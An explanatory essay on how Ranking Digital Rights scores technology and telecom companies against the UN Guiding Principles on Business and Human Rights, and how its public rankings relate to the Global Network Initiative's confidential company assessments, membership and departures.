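# Ranking Digital Rights, the Global Network Initiative and the UN's work on business and human rights

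## The three bodies of work and how they came to be connected

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) is a research initiative that scores large technology and telecommunications companies on what they publicly disclose about their users' privacy and freedom of expression. It first published its ranking, the RDR Index, in 2015. RDR drew heavily on two earlier bodies of work. One is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs), 31 principles from 2011 on what states and companies owe people whose rights business affects. The other is the work of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), an organisation in which companies, civil society groups, academics and investors jointly set standards for handling government demands to censor users or hand over their data.

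The UNGPs are a text addressed to every business. GNI is a membership body whose rules bind only the companies that choose to join. RDR chooses which companies to score and does not need their consent.

### GNI: a response to censorship and surveillance

In 2004 the Chinese authorities arrested the journalist Shi Tao, who had sent information from a personal Yahoo e-mail account. They had identified Shi by demanding personal information from Yahoo's Hong Kong office, and Yahoo had complied without knowing why they wanted it. Shi was sentenced to ten years in prison. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ joins launch of Global Network Initiative* (2008), the case prompted human rights groups to demand stronger protections from companies doing business worldwide. *Theory and Strategy* (2015), an early strategy paper from Ranking Digital Rights, recounts that Google and Microsoft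 had also been criticized for assisting censorship and surveillance in China and other countries.

The three companies launched GNI on 28 October 2008 with human rights groups, academics and socially responsible investors. The talks had taken two years according to the Committee to Protect Journalists, and nearly three according to the Berkman Center, a Harvard internet research institute that helped with the drafting. The Berkman Center's project page, *Global Network Initiative*, lists the telecommunications companies Vodafone, France Telecom and TeliaSonera among the participants, but the launch announcement named only the three internet companies. By June 2017 GNI had twelve company members, including Vodafone, Orange (the renamed France Telecom) and Telia, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes the Open Technology Institute at New America* (2017).

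A company that joins the GNI must be more open with its users, assess the human rights risks of what it does, and ask governments for the legal rationale behind their actions. It must also train its employees, challenge human rights violations, give whistle-blowers a channel for reporting breaches of the GNI Principles, and accept periodic review by an independent assessor. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a founding member, conceded that these measures could not guarantee an end to cases like Shi's.

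GNI is a multi-stakeholder initiative: companies govern it jointly with other groups and cannot control its decisions alone. GNI's *Fact Sheet* describes a board with equal numbers of company and non-company representatives and an independent chair. This arrangement lets companies and their critics discuss difficult cases in confidence, but outsiders see much less than the participants do, which turned out to matter a good deal for RDR.

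### The UN Guiding Principles

While GNI's founders were negotiating, there was a larger argument at the United Nations about business and human rights. Human rights treaties generally place obligations on states, so it was unclear what responsibilities a company had beyond obeying local law. Maréchal (2015), in *Ranking Digital Rights*, recounts how the UN Human Rights Commission failed to negotiate a binding treaty for the private sector, after which Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked the Harvard professor John Ruggie to find a mechanism that business would accept and that could work in the short term. Human rights organisations that wanted a treaty opposed the idea at first.

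Ruggie held the UN mandate from 2005 to 2011. He convened 47 consultations and expert meetings, according to the UN human rights office's (OHCHR) guide, *Frequently Asked Questions about the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014). In 2008, the year GNI launched, he presented the "protect, respect and remedy" framework. The Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental human rights body, welcomed it and asked for a version that states and companies could put into practice. That version became the UNGPs, which the Council endorsed on 16 June 2011.

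The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights rest on three pillars. States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including businesses. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. Victims need access to effective remedy, through the courts or other grievance procedures.

RDR's work belongs mainly to the second pillar, whose foundations are Principles 11 to 15 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing on people's rights and should address harms they are involved in. This responsibility applies whether or not the state meets its own obligations, and it goes beyond complying with national law. So a phone company in a country with no privacy statute is still responsible for respecting its customers' privacy.

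Principle 12 covers, at a minimum, the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights (the Universal Declaration and the two main covenants) and the core labour rights of the International Labour Organization. The Universal Declaration already includes privacy and freedom of expression, so no new rights were needed for the internet.

Under Principle 13, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities. It should also try to prevent or mitigate harm directly linked to its products or services through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to that harm. The United Nations gives an example of complicity that roughly matches the Shi Tao case: a company passes customer information to a state, which then uses it to track down and punish dissidents.

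Principle 14 extends the responsibility to companies of every size, sector and ownership structure, though a small firm may meet it by simpler means, depending on how severe its impacts are. Principle 15 then turns the general responsibility into three things a company should have in place:

- a policy commitment to respect human rights
- a human rights due diligence process, which is a continuing effort to identify, prevent, mitigate and account for its effects on human rights
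- processes for remedying harm that it causes or to which it contributes

The official commentary on Principle 15 adds that companies need to "know and show" that they respect human rights. The responsibility to show this makes a ranking possible, because an outsider can look for the evidence and note where there is none.

The UNGPs have no legal force of their own. They are not a treaty that states can ratify, and the preamble rules out reading them as "creating new international law obligations". They also have no dedicated accountability mechanism. The Human Rights Council appointed a Working Group of five independent experts, but its job is to promote the UNGPs, visit countries that invite it, and write to governments and others about concerns it receives. People with a complaint against a company can sometimes go to a National Contact Point, an office that states set up under separate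 guidelines issued by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

OHCHR rejects the conclusion that the UNGPs are "just voluntary". In its guide, it points out that the state's duty rests on binding treaties, that domestic law often reflects parts of the corporate responsibility, and that a company that ignores the parts not reflected in law may still answer to the "court of public opinion". This is a fair reply, but the public needs information to judge companies, and in 2011 nobody was collecting it systematically for technology companies.

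The Global Network Initiative (GNI) published its principles almost three years before the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs) existed, so the original text could not have been based on them. Both drew on the same older human rights law. GNI now describes its principles and guidelines as informed by the UNGPs.

### RDR and the gap it set out to fill

Rebecca MacKinnon, a former CNN bureau chief in Beijing and Tokyo, had helped launch GNI. In 2012 she published *Consent of the Networked*, a book on how governments and companies exercise power over internet users without enough accountability. Some readers asked what she was going to do about it, and Ranking Digital Rights later described itself as her answer.

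Ranking Digital Rights dates its founding to 2013, but its initial research began in the second half of 2012, according to its *Methodology Development*. Two meetings with outside groups, in late 2012 and spring 2013, shaped the focus of the ranking. Researchers in several countries then carried out case studies of companies from mid-2013 to early 2014. They found that several company representatives did not at first see what their work had to do with human rights, and that some people outside North America and Western Europe regarded human rights as a "Western" concept with no bearing on their country.

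Some interviewees also raised a harder objection. Because companies operate under different laws, they thought it would be fairer to grade each one against the law of its own country. Ranking Digital Rights decided against this. It argued that enforcing national law is the job of national regulators, and that a ranking tied to national law could be counterproductive where that law contravenes international standards on expression and privacy. RDR acknowledged that a company may therefore score badly largely because of where it has its headquarters, but answered that the low score would show lawmakers that their rules are making their own companies uncompetitive on rights. The decision seems right in principle, since Principle 11 also reaches beyond national law, but it means that a reader cannot take a score as a pure measure of a company's goodwill.

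In its 2015 strategy paper, RDR identified two gaps. First, users, advocates, investors and policymakers lacked consistent data for comparing how companies' policies affected expression and privacy. Second, GNI reached only some companies. RDR praised GNI's principles but pointed out that membership was "limited to companies who already want to be compliant". It gave the example of Intel, HP and AMD, which had strong records on human rights and labour in their supply chains and ranked well on those subjects, but whose performance on expression and privacy there was no way to assess. Microsoft, by contrast, belonged to GNI and was known to be working on both issues.

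A public ranking was meant to help in several ways. Weak companies would have a reason to improve before the next edition, and strong ones would get good publicity. Employees who already cared about the issue had told RDR's researchers that they needed evidence to persuade senior management. RDR worked with Sustainalytics, an investment research firm, to give investors data they could use. Campaigners would be able to show a company exactly where a competitor did better.

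At the time, it was unclear how well any of this worked. Maréchal, who was not a detached observer, having drafted the document from which RDR adapted its strategy paper, listed the effectiveness of rankings as a topic for future research and warned that causality would be hard to establish. Maréchal thought foundations' willingness to keep paying for rankings suggested at least that donors believed in them.

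MacKinnon, a founding member of GNI's board, was still on it during much of this preparation. She resigned in 2014 to avoid any real or perceived conflict of interest, according to a footnote in the strategy paper, because GNI board members see confidential information about the assessments of member companies. RDR scores companies on what they disclose publicly. A director who had also read private reviews of some of those companies would have known things the researchers could not use, and people would have asked where any surprising score came from.

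The first RDR Index followed in November 2015 and covered 16 internet and telecommunications companies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ranking Digital Rights*. RDR ranked GNI members and non-members together, scoring them on indicators that each split a single standard into narrower questions. The 2017 edition covered 22 companies and the 2019 edition 24.

### RDR's hosts, and whether it ever joined GNI

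Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) was based at New America, a think tank in Washington, for its first decade. It described itself as an independent project affiliated with the Open Technology Institute, New America's technology policy group. Its funders at one point included the Ford and MacArthur foundations and the US State Department's human rights bureau. On 1 January 2024 RDR moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), a non-profit that ranks 2,000 large companies on their contribution to the UN's development goals. The WBA's *Transition of Ranking Digital Rights from New America* presents the move as a way to join a broader international benchmarking effort.

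That arrangement lasted about two years. In 2026 RDR became an independent initiative under the fiscal sponsorship of Superbloom Design. A fiscal sponsor is an established organisation that handles the money and legal administration for an unincorporated project. RDR announced the change in *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, where it thanked WBA for its support and counted seven editions of the RDR Index so far. It also described funding cuts in the field since early 2025 and pressure on accountability groups to accept corporate money.

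The documented GNI memberships belong to RDR's hosts, not to RDR itself. The Open Technology Institute joined in June 2017, and GNI's announcement does not mention RDR. WBA joined in 2024, soon after taking RDR in. The *GNI Annual Report 2024* lists WBA as a new member but links its name to WBA's page about RDR, which suggests that RDR's work was the reason for WBA's interest.

The personal ties are closer than the formal ones. Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Team*, a staff page from the New America years, lists Jessica Dheere, then RDR's director, as co-chair of GNI's policy committee. It also shows that Jan Rydzak, now RDR's executive director, had been a policy fellow at GNI. David Kaye, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression from 2014 to 2020, chaired GNI's board until August 2024, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes David Kaye as New Member* (2024).

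In August 2026 MacKinnon also rejoined GNI, as an individual academic member (Global Network Initiative, *GNI Welcomes New Member*, 2026). She no longer runs RDR, but she is one of its four Community Advisors, who help to shape the focus of its work and vouch for its quality, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Who We Are*. GNI has widened access to the confidential material that led her to resign. Only board members used to see the company assessments, but since 2024 an Accountability Committee has taken over that role, and any GNI member is eligible to take part. GNI's announcement does not mention MacKinnon joining the committee, but if she did, the conflict of 2014 could return in a milder form.

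## How RDR turns the UN Guiding Principles into scores

The UNGPs expect a company to make a policy commitment, carry out due diligence and provide remedy. These expectations are too broad to score, because a company that publishes one paragraph on human rights and a company that publishes a forty-page report could both claim to meet them. RDR therefore breaks each expectation into narrow questions that a researcher can answer by reading a company's website.

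The current method, described in Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards*, has 58 indicators, up from 31 in 2015. Eleven concern governance, 24 concern freedom of expression and information, and 23 concern privacy. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) said in a press release that it scores more than 300 separate aspects of company policy.

### The scoring rule

Each indicator consists of elements, and for each element the researcher picks one of five answers:

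- Yes (full disclosure): 100 points
- Partial: 50 points
- No disclosure found: 0 points
- No (the company covers the subject but does not tell users what the element asks for): 0 points
- Not applicable: left out of the average

The average of the elements is the indicator's score, and the average across the indicators is the company's total.

Indicator G4a has eleven elements and covers whether a company assesses the human rights risks that come from governments and their laws. Suppose a phone company reports that it studies how the law affects expression and privacy wherever it operates, and that it examines the risks to both rights from its existing and new services. That earns full credit, 100 points each, on six elements. The company also says that its executives receive the results and that it repeats the exercise "periodically". Both statements are vague, so each earns partial credit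 of 50 points. It publishes nothing about follow-up studies, outside assurance or the outside reviewer's accreditation, so those three elements score zero. The company's score is the average, (6 × 100 + 2 × 50 + 3 × 0)/11, or about 64. If one of the three zero-scoring elements did not apply to the company, RDR would divide by ten instead and the score would be 70.

A company that hires an outside reviewer but doesn't tell the public gets the same zero as a company that never considered hiring one.

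Two teams of researchers check each answer, and RDR's staff settle their disagreements and compare the results across companies. Companies then see their preliminary results and can object, but RDR changes a score only if the company points to a public document that supports the change. RDR leaves anything published after a cut-off date for the next edition.

### The governance indicators and the principles behind them

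RDR wants companies' governance disclosure to "at least follow, and ideally surpass" the UNGPs and industry standards such as GNI's. However, the indicator guidance in its *Corporate Accountability Index Research Indicators* (2020) cites a particular UN principle only twice, Principle 16 for G1 and Principle 31 for G6a. The other links in this table are inferences from the wording of the two texts. The table leaves out G5, on stakeholder engagement, which has more to do with GNI.

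| Indicator | What the company should disclose | Closest UN principle | Source of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A policy commitment to human rights | 16 | RDR |
| G2 | Oversight by the board, executives and managers | 16, 19 | Inferred |
| G3 | Staff training and whistleblowing | 16 | Inferred |
| G4a–e | Human rights impact assessments | 17, 18, 19 | Inferred |
| G6a | Complaints and remedy | 31, also 22 and 29 | RDR for 31, the rest inferred |
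| G6b | Appeals against content moderation | 29, 31 | Inferred |

**G1** has three elements. Under Principle 16, a company should publish a statement of its commitment to human rights, approved at its most senior level. For the first two elements, RDR looks for an explicit commitment to human rights that includes freedom of expression, and another that includes privacy. The third, a commitment to human rights in the use of algorithms, comes from a 2020 recommendation by the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation.

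**G2** has six elements, which check whether the board, an executive and a manager are each responsible for expression and for privacy. Principle 19 lets the company decide which is "the appropriate level and function" for this responsibility. RDR is stricter and expects all three levels to be responsible for both rights. In its latest telecommunications ranking, Ranking Digital Rights (2026) advised Deutsche Telekom to demonstrate that its Supervisory Board clearly oversees risks to these rights.

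**G3** is about whether the commitment reaches the staff. RDR reasons that people who write code, review requests for user data or answer customers' questions can directly affect users' rights. The UN's commentary on Principle 16 also mentions training. The whistleblowing elements look closer to GNI's membership rules. RDR is fairly lenient on these, since a general whistleblower programme can earn credit if the company's other commitments make clear that it would accept a complaint about privacy or expression.

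**G4** is by far the largest group, with 44 of the 80 governance elements. Principle 17 sets out human rights due diligence in general, and Principle 18 deals with identifying and assessing harm. RDR splits the task by where the harm might come from:

- G4a: governments and their laws
- G4b: the company's enforcement of its own rules
- G4c: targeted advertising
- G4d: algorithmic systems
- G4e: zero-rating, where a customer can use certain services without using up a data allowance

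In each case RDR also checks whether the company carries out assessments on a regular schedule, looks further into any concerns an assessment raises, has senior management consider the assessments, and has an accredited outsider assure them. The senior management element roughly corresponds to Principle 19, under which a company should act on what its assessments find.

Under Principle 20, a company should track whether its response to a harm is working, but none of the 44 elements covers whether the company changed a product after an assessment or whether the change helped anyone. RDR also does not expect companies to publish detailed results, because the results may be sensitive. A company could therefore get full marks on G4 without publishing anything its assessments found.

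**G6a** has nine elements on the complaints procedure, including its timeframes, the number of complaints and evidence that the company provides remedy. RDR summarises Principle 31 as calling for clear, accessible and predictable procedures. The principle also requires a grievance mechanism to be equitable and its outcomes to respect human rights. RDR has no element for these two requirements, which are much harder to judge from a website.

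G6b applies the same approach to users whose posts or accounts a platform has restricted. Its eleven elements include a review by someone who was not involved in the original decision, a statement of reasons, and an explanation of automation's role in the appeal. The UNGPs contain nothing so detailed because they apply to mines and clothing factories as well as social networks.

### Where RDR is more specific than the UN

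RDR added most of the material on advertising and algorithms in 2020. It had published draft indicators in October 2019, after hearing from more than 90 experts, and then tested them in a pilot study. Most companies' scores fell in the 2020 edition because of the new indicators, according to a footnote in Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026). A drop that year is therefore poor evidence that a company got worse.

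The additions also introduced a third right, non-discrimination. Advertisers can show people different advertisements according to their race, health or sexual orientation, traits that a platform may only have inferred. RDR argues that such targeting can harm a population even when it is legal and harms no one immediately. The worry about zero-rating is that a phone company steers customers towards the services it has chosen to make free, and that the scheme may also be used to collect data about them.

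The 47 indicators on expression and privacy cover companies' daily practice in more detail. RDR bases them on the rights defined in the Universal Declaration and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so they don't match the UN Guiding Principles one-to-one. Some are very specific. For example, an app's terms of service should never be more than "two taps away". Companies should say how long they keep each type of user information and what they infer about people from it, and should turn targeted advertising off by default. Phone companies should explain how they handle government orders to shut down the network and say how many they obey.

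### The generative AI standards

In June 2023 RDR began to extend the method to chatbots and image generators. Its *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* (2023) covered consumer services that produce text or still images, and its *Call for Feedback* (2023) turned these general standards into draft indicators in October. RDR planned to average the elements of each indicator as usual and combine the results with some of its 58 existing indicators.

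Rogoff, Crabbe-Field and Nabors acknowledged in *Introducing RDR’s Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* that the accountability standards borrow heavily from the existing index. The draft indicator on impact assessment, A1, takes four elements almost unchanged from G4d: whether the company assesses risks to expression, privacy and non-discrimination, and whether it does so regularly. The draft indicator on remedy, A2, condenses the nine elements of G6a into five by treating the different rights together. A3, on stakeholder engagement, covers whether the company has contact with civil society or the people affected, and whether that contact is sustained. RDR hoped A3 would encourage generative AI companies to start a forum where they could meet all the groups concerned, since none yet existed.

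RDR's treatment of the supply chain was new. Many services run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, owned by another company. RDR still held the company offering the service responsible to its users. That company would have to explain how it had determined that the model's provider assessed human rights risks properly, and to pursue a user's complaint with the provider on the user's behalf.

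Under the preliminary standards from June, a company should commit to changing or ending projects that it found likely to harm people. A1, from October, has no such element, so the gap in G4 would have carried over to generative AI.

RDR promised a Generative AI Accountability Scorecard for late 2023 but appears never to have published it. In July 2026, RDR still had a notice on its website promising the scorecard "soon". When it became independent that year, RDR announced a new programme on the transparency, power and partnerships of generative AI companies, but did not mention the scorecard in the announcement. There is no sign yet of any results from that programme.

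For now RDR scores AI through its main index, which has 36 elements on algorithmic systems spread over ten indicators. Ucciferri's *Signal vs. noise* reported that the twelve telecommunications companies averaged 15% on these elements in 2026. Six explicitly committed to human rights in their use of algorithms, and another four had only broader principles on "AI ethics". Half disclosed how they assess the effects of algorithms on rights. These are useful findings about phone companies, but the 2023 drafts would have measured other things, such as whether a chatbot's owner had checked the model it runs on.

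### Is the standard unfair where the law is restrictive?

When critics accused Yahoo of helping to imprison Shi Tao, its co-founder Jerry Yang reportedly answered that the company was simply complying with local law. George (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Social Media Corporations*, replied that a company can obey the law and still be accused of aiding abuse. Few people at RDR would disagree. But a company from a restrictive country has a stronger case than Yahoo had, because it cannot choose to stay out of its home market.

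RDR's method makes this worse in two ways. First, when a company's policies differ by country, RDR judges those for its home market, such as Norway for Telenor and Qatar for Ooredoo. Companies from freer countries are therefore judged where they are least constrained, while those from restrictive countries may be judged where they are most constrained. Second, none of the five possible answers means "the law forbids us to publish this", so a company under a gag order gets the same zero as one that chooses not to publish.

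Even so, RDR has kept a universal standard. According to George, one of the project's original aims was to identify the legal and political factors that prevent companies from respecting users' rights, and a low score can indicate a bad law as well as a reluctant company. The UNGPs support this approach. Under Principle 23, when national law conflicts with international human rights, a company should look for ways to honour those rights as far as it can.

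Recent rankings suggest that national law leaves companies more room to improve their governance disclosure than they might admit. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) noted improvements in this area at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. In the 2026 telecommunications ranking, e& of the United Arab Emirates gained more than 20 points on governance. Ooredoo's total rose from 9 to 14, mostly because it disclosed more about oversight by its board and executives.

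A freer legal environment does not guarantee openness either. Ranking Digital Rights found that only AT&T, MTN and Telefónica published any data on government orders to block web addresses or restrict accounts. The European companies Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telenor and Vodafone published none. South Africa's MTN was the only one of the twelve companies to commit to notifying users affected by a shutdown.

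Still, Ooredoo came last again. Companies in the Gulf and China gained in governance, where a company can usually improve without confronting the state. The objection is therefore weak for the governance indicators G1 to G4 and much stronger for the indicators on censorship and surveillance, and a company's total score combines both kinds of indicator.

### Does scoring disclosure reward paperwork?

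RDR scores what companies publish, which gives an advantage to companies with good lawyers and active communications departments. Most foundation models, for example, learn from personal information that their developers collected from the web without consent. RDR judged that consent was not attainable at that scale, and its generative AI drafts went as far as offering full credit on one element for a clear explanation of why the developer could not ask for it.

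Scholars have studied this problem in a similar ranking, the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which applies the UNGPs to sectors such as mining and clothing. Since 2019 it has been part of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which hosted RDR until 2026. *Ranking for human rights*, a journal article on the benchmark, concludes that its indicators lead companies to see their responsibility as much in terms of policies and procedures as in terms of actual effects on people. The article cites a warning by Harrison and Sekalala (2015) that rankings built on companies' own reports may give those companies superficial legitimacy.

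Rio Tinto was among the benchmark's top companies in 2019, but in May 2020 it destroyed two sacred Aboriginal caves in Western Australia. After 35 Australian groups called for it to lose its ranking, the benchmark's staff added a statement to its result. They had removed the score of another mining company, Vale, after a dam it owned in Brazil collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. In 2021 the staff revised the method to give more weight to performance, which now makes up 45% of the score, including 20% for how companies respond to serious allegations.

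The article does not examine RDR and warns against generalising from its one case, but RDR looks more vulnerable on this point than that case. It has no category for serious allegations and does not count journalists' accounts of what a company did. If a highly ranked platform handed a dissident's messages to the police, its score would stay the same unless its published policies changed.

There is a good argument for scoring disclosure. It is often part of what internet and phone companies owe their users, whereas a mining company's policy document is far removed from the harm at the mine. Someone whose account has disappeared needs to know why and how to appeal, and a phone customer cannot refuse data collection that nobody has mentioned. Figures on how many government demands a company received and obeyed are also evidence of its conduct, even if the company compiled them itself. RDR defends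 its method on more practical grounds, arguing that high but achievable standards give companies a road map and give advocates and investors a basis for pressing them to improve.

The paperwork objection applies most strongly to the governance indicators, which have limited weight. If all 58 indicators applied, a company with perfect governance scores and zeros on the rest would get about 19 out of 100. But companies find these points easier to earn. The World Benchmarking Alliance's results page, *Ranking Digital Rights Index*, gives Telefónica 80 for governance and 38 for freedom of expression, Meta 64 and 38, and Apple 50 and 22.

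RDR's 2026 results show the same pattern. All twelve telecommunications companies disclosed some form of human rights or risk assessment for the first time, and the average total score rose from 29 in 2022 to 34. Yet none published data on the content or accounts it had restricted under its own rules, and only three committed to pushing back against inappropriate shutdown orders. RDR concluded that companies had improved less in areas where users are directly exposed to harm than in governance. It thought a 2023 EU directive on sustainability reporting might explain some of the gains, because the directive emphasises board oversight and risk management, where companies had improved most.

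## How RDR's public ranking and GNI's assessments fit together

RDR's researchers work from public documents, so they cannot tell whether a company follows its own policies. GNI's assessors can read internal files and interview staff, but the public sees only a summary of what they find. Each procedure therefore makes up for some of what the other lacks. RDR also gives companies credit for taking part in GNI.

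### The two procedures side by side

| | RDR | GNI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those RDR selects | Those that join |
| Evidence | Public documents | Public and internal documents, staff interviews, case studies |
| Harms covered | Harms from governments, other outsiders and the company itself | Harms from government demands and restrictions |
| Who examines the company | RDR's researchers | An accredited assessor chosen by the company |
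| Who decides | RDR's staff | GNI's Board, after a members' committee |
| Result | A score from 0 to 100 | A finding on "good faith" and recommendations |
| What the public sees | The answer on every element | A summary, with some cases anonymised |

After a year of GNI membership, a company assesses itself by answering GNI's standard questions and presents the answers to the Board for information only. From then on, an outside assessor reviews the company every two to three years, according to the *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024).

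The company chooses its assessor from a GNI-accredited pool and agrees on the cost and timetable with the assessor. In the process review, the assessor checks that the company has the systems, policies and procedures it needs to carry out the GNI Principles. The case studies, usually eight, show how those procedures worked in practice. GNI suggests that four of them examine specific government demands, with at least two on expression and two on privacy. A case can also cover how the company operates in a particular country.

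The company may write the first draft of most of this material and has also picked its assessor, which looks rather favorable to it. As safeguards, GNI requires the assessor to verify the drafts, comment on each case and take responsibility for the whole report. Aung (2024), in *Adapting GNI’s Assessment Process to Meet Evolving Expectations*, adds that GNI's non-company members nominate cases.

GNI's Board then decides whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to implement the GNI Principles and is improving over time. This decision does little to distinguish strong companies from weak ones. GNI's *2021/2022 Company Assessments* lists eleven companies in the fourth cycle, including Google, Meta, Orange and Vodafone, and the Board reached the same favourable finding on all of them. The recommendations differ more between companies. GNI's public reports combine the case studies and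 anonymise some of them. GNI's *Assessment Reports* page says this preserves companies' ability to keep resisting overbroad demands. RDR's public ranking is therefore more useful for comparing individual companies, such as Orange and Vodafone.

### What GNI changed for the 2024–2025 cycle

The fifth assessment cycle began on 1 July 2024 with what Aung (2025), in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*, calls the most significant changes so far. The first is that a task force from the Accountability Committee, whose members must meet training and confidentiality requirements, now reads each report and makes an initial determination. The Board sees the same documents and still makes the final decision.

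GNI also staggered the timetable, because reviewing eleven companies at about the same time had become too much work. It planned to assess every company by the end of 2025 but seems to have fallen behind. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) lists six companies that completed assessments in 2025 (Google, Meta, MTN, Verizon, Wikimedia and Zoom) and places the assessments of Microsoft, Nokia, Ericsson and Cloudflare in 2026.

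GNI has also changed its assessments in response to new laws. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to commission independent audits, and a GNI assessor can now use such an audit to verify part of a company's due diligence. GNI keeps the detailed instructions for this confidential to protect companies' employees in restrictive countries.

GNI also tailored the questions to different kinds of company. Equipment makers, for example, rarely receive government demands themselves, so their assessors look more at how they vet customers before a sale. The case studies now cover companies' due diligence on AI and less direct forms of government pressure, such as vague laws against "harmful" content.

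### What each procedure can find out

MTN went through both procedures at about the same time. Anjum reports that GNI's assessment praised the practical design of MTN's Digital Human Rights Playbook but recommended simplifying it and adapting it for non-expert regional staff. RDR could not have learned this from a website. Ranking Digital Rights' *MTN Group Limited* gave MTN 67% for governance, the second-highest score among the telecommunications companies. It also found that MTN does not disclose how long it keeps users' data or whether it assesses the risks of targeted advertising, topics largely outside GNI's remit.

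Confidentiality can be useful to companies under government pressure. RDR recounts that in January 2026 the Iranian authorities removed the chief executive of Irancell, MTN's Iranian affiliate, for delays in carrying out a shutdown order. A company in that position can hardly publish its deliberations. Ndiwalana's essay for RDR, *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands*, explains that companies have long used GNI's assessments and rapid-response calls to share information they consider too risky to make public.

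But a company can also withhold information the public ought to have. MTN's first transparency report showed that Iran made by far the most government demands for user data. MTN later replaced the report with a version that left out the Iranian figures. It argues that its 49% stake in Irancell does not let it influence the company's management. Ndiwalana considers the omission glaring. RDR noticed it but still gave MTN a near-perfect score in 2026 on the indicator for explaining how it handles demands for user data.

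Telenor's record in Myanmar shows that a company can make sincere efforts and publish good policies, the things GNI and RDR credit, and still fail badly where it matters most. GNI's Board found in the 2021/2022 cycle that Telenor was making good-faith efforts, and RDR ranked it third for governance in 2026. Yet RDR's *Telenor ASA* recounts that Norway's National Contact Point found in 2024 that the company had breached international standards on human rights due diligence in Myanmar. In 2026, in response to legal action, Telenor admitted giving the military junta call logs and location data of suspected opponents.

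### How GNI counts in RDR's scores

RDR uses GNI's standards as a benchmark for governance and treats GNI's public material as possible evidence for G2 (senior oversight) and G4 (impact assessment). GNI's reviews can also help companies meet G4a's elements on outside assurance. MTN, for example, received credit under G4 because it was a GNI member and had been through a GNI assessment before RDR's cut-off date.

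RDR considers some outside reviewers better than others. Telefónica switched from BSR, a consultancy that specialises in social responsibility, to Deloitte for its impact assessments. Ranking Digital Rights' *Telefónica, S.A* lists this change among the reasons for the company's weaker governance disclosure, because Telefónica's documents no longer name a credible human rights organisation as assurer.

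The clearest link is G5, on stakeholder engagement. Ranking Digital Rights' *G5. Stakeholder engagement and accountability* sets out three elements:

1. Does the company belong to a multi-stakeholder initiative that addresses the full range of risks to users' expression, privacy and freedom from discrimination?
2. If not, does it belong to another organisation that regularly engages with people outside industry and government on expression and privacy?
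3. If it belongs to neither, does it disclose that it meets people whose rights it affects, or their representatives?

RDR names GNI as an example of a multi-stakeholder initiative but gives its members only partial credit on the first element, reasoning that GNI deals solely with government demands while at least half of RDR's method concerns other threats. "Solely" is a little strong now that GNI's case studies cover AI due diligence. But partial credit still seems right, because a GNI assessment does not show whether a company enforces its own content rules fairly or targets advertisements responsibly.

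RDR used to mark the second and third elements "not applicable" for GNI members and stopped when it introduced the partial-credit rule. The guidance is undated, but the first element mentions discrimination, which RDR added to the index in 2020, so the change most likely came with that revision.

Treating the other two elements as not applicable can change the score considerably. A GNI member that gets partial credit on the first element and publishes nothing else about its contact with stakeholders would score 50 if the other two were not applicable, because the average would include only the first. If all three elements counted, it would score (50 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 17.

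The table shows the results of this in 2026. The element scores are from RDR's results page, also titled *G5. Stakeholder engagement and accountability*, and the membership column gives each company's status on 31 August 2025, RDR's cut-off date.

| Company | GNI membership | G5 elements 1, 2, 3 | G5 score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica | Left in 2022 | 0, 0, 100 | 33 | 57 |
| MTN | Member | 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 42 |
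| América Móvil | No | 0, 0, 50 | 17 | 41 |
| Deutsche Telekom | No | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Vodafone | Left in 2024–25 | 0, 0, 50 | 17 | 39 |
| AT&T | No | 0, 0, 100 | 33 | 38 |
| Telenor | Member | 50, 0, 100 | 50 | 38 |
| Orange | Member | 50, 0, 100 | 50 | 36 |
| e& | No | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Axiata | No | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Bharti Airtel | No | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Ooredoo | No | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 14 |

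Under G5, AT&T gets 33 points for disclosing that it meets the people affected by its business, or their representatives, while joining GNI is worth only 17. This is odd, because RDR's guidance puts great weight on accountability that companies do not control, and holding such meetings is a weaker commitment than joining GNI.

### Why companies left GNI

Four of the twelve companies belonged to GNI when RDR assessed them in 2022: MTN, Orange, Telenor and Vodafone. Only Orange and Telenor remain. Telefónica had already left in 2022.

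Vodafone is the only one with a public explanation for leaving GNI. In its *Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment*, the company says it left after its 2022 assessment to focus on its "broader human rights risks" and on governance and controls at group level. Vodacom, its African subsidiary, applied for observer status at GNI at the same time. Ranking Digital Rights dates the departure to 2024–25 and reports that Vodafone also promised to keep applying GNI's principles.

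Ranking Digital Rights' *Vodafone Group Plc* blames the exit for weaker disclosure on due diligence and less outside oversight. Vodafone's total score fell from 41 to 39 and its rank from second to fifth, though RDR also attributed this to competitors' progress and poorer disclosure on government demands.

MTN's departure is harder to explain. When it joined in May 2022, it described membership as an example of its commitment to digital human rights (Benamara, 2022, *MTN Group Joins the Global Network Initiative*). According to RDR's company page, MTN withdrew in early 2026, alongside Yahoo, for reasons that remain unclear. RDR's executive summary puts MTN's exit in 2024–25, but the company page is more specific and fits better with the credit MTN received as a member. Telefónica does not appear to have given a reason either, and GNI does not seem to have commented publicly on why any of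 these companies left.

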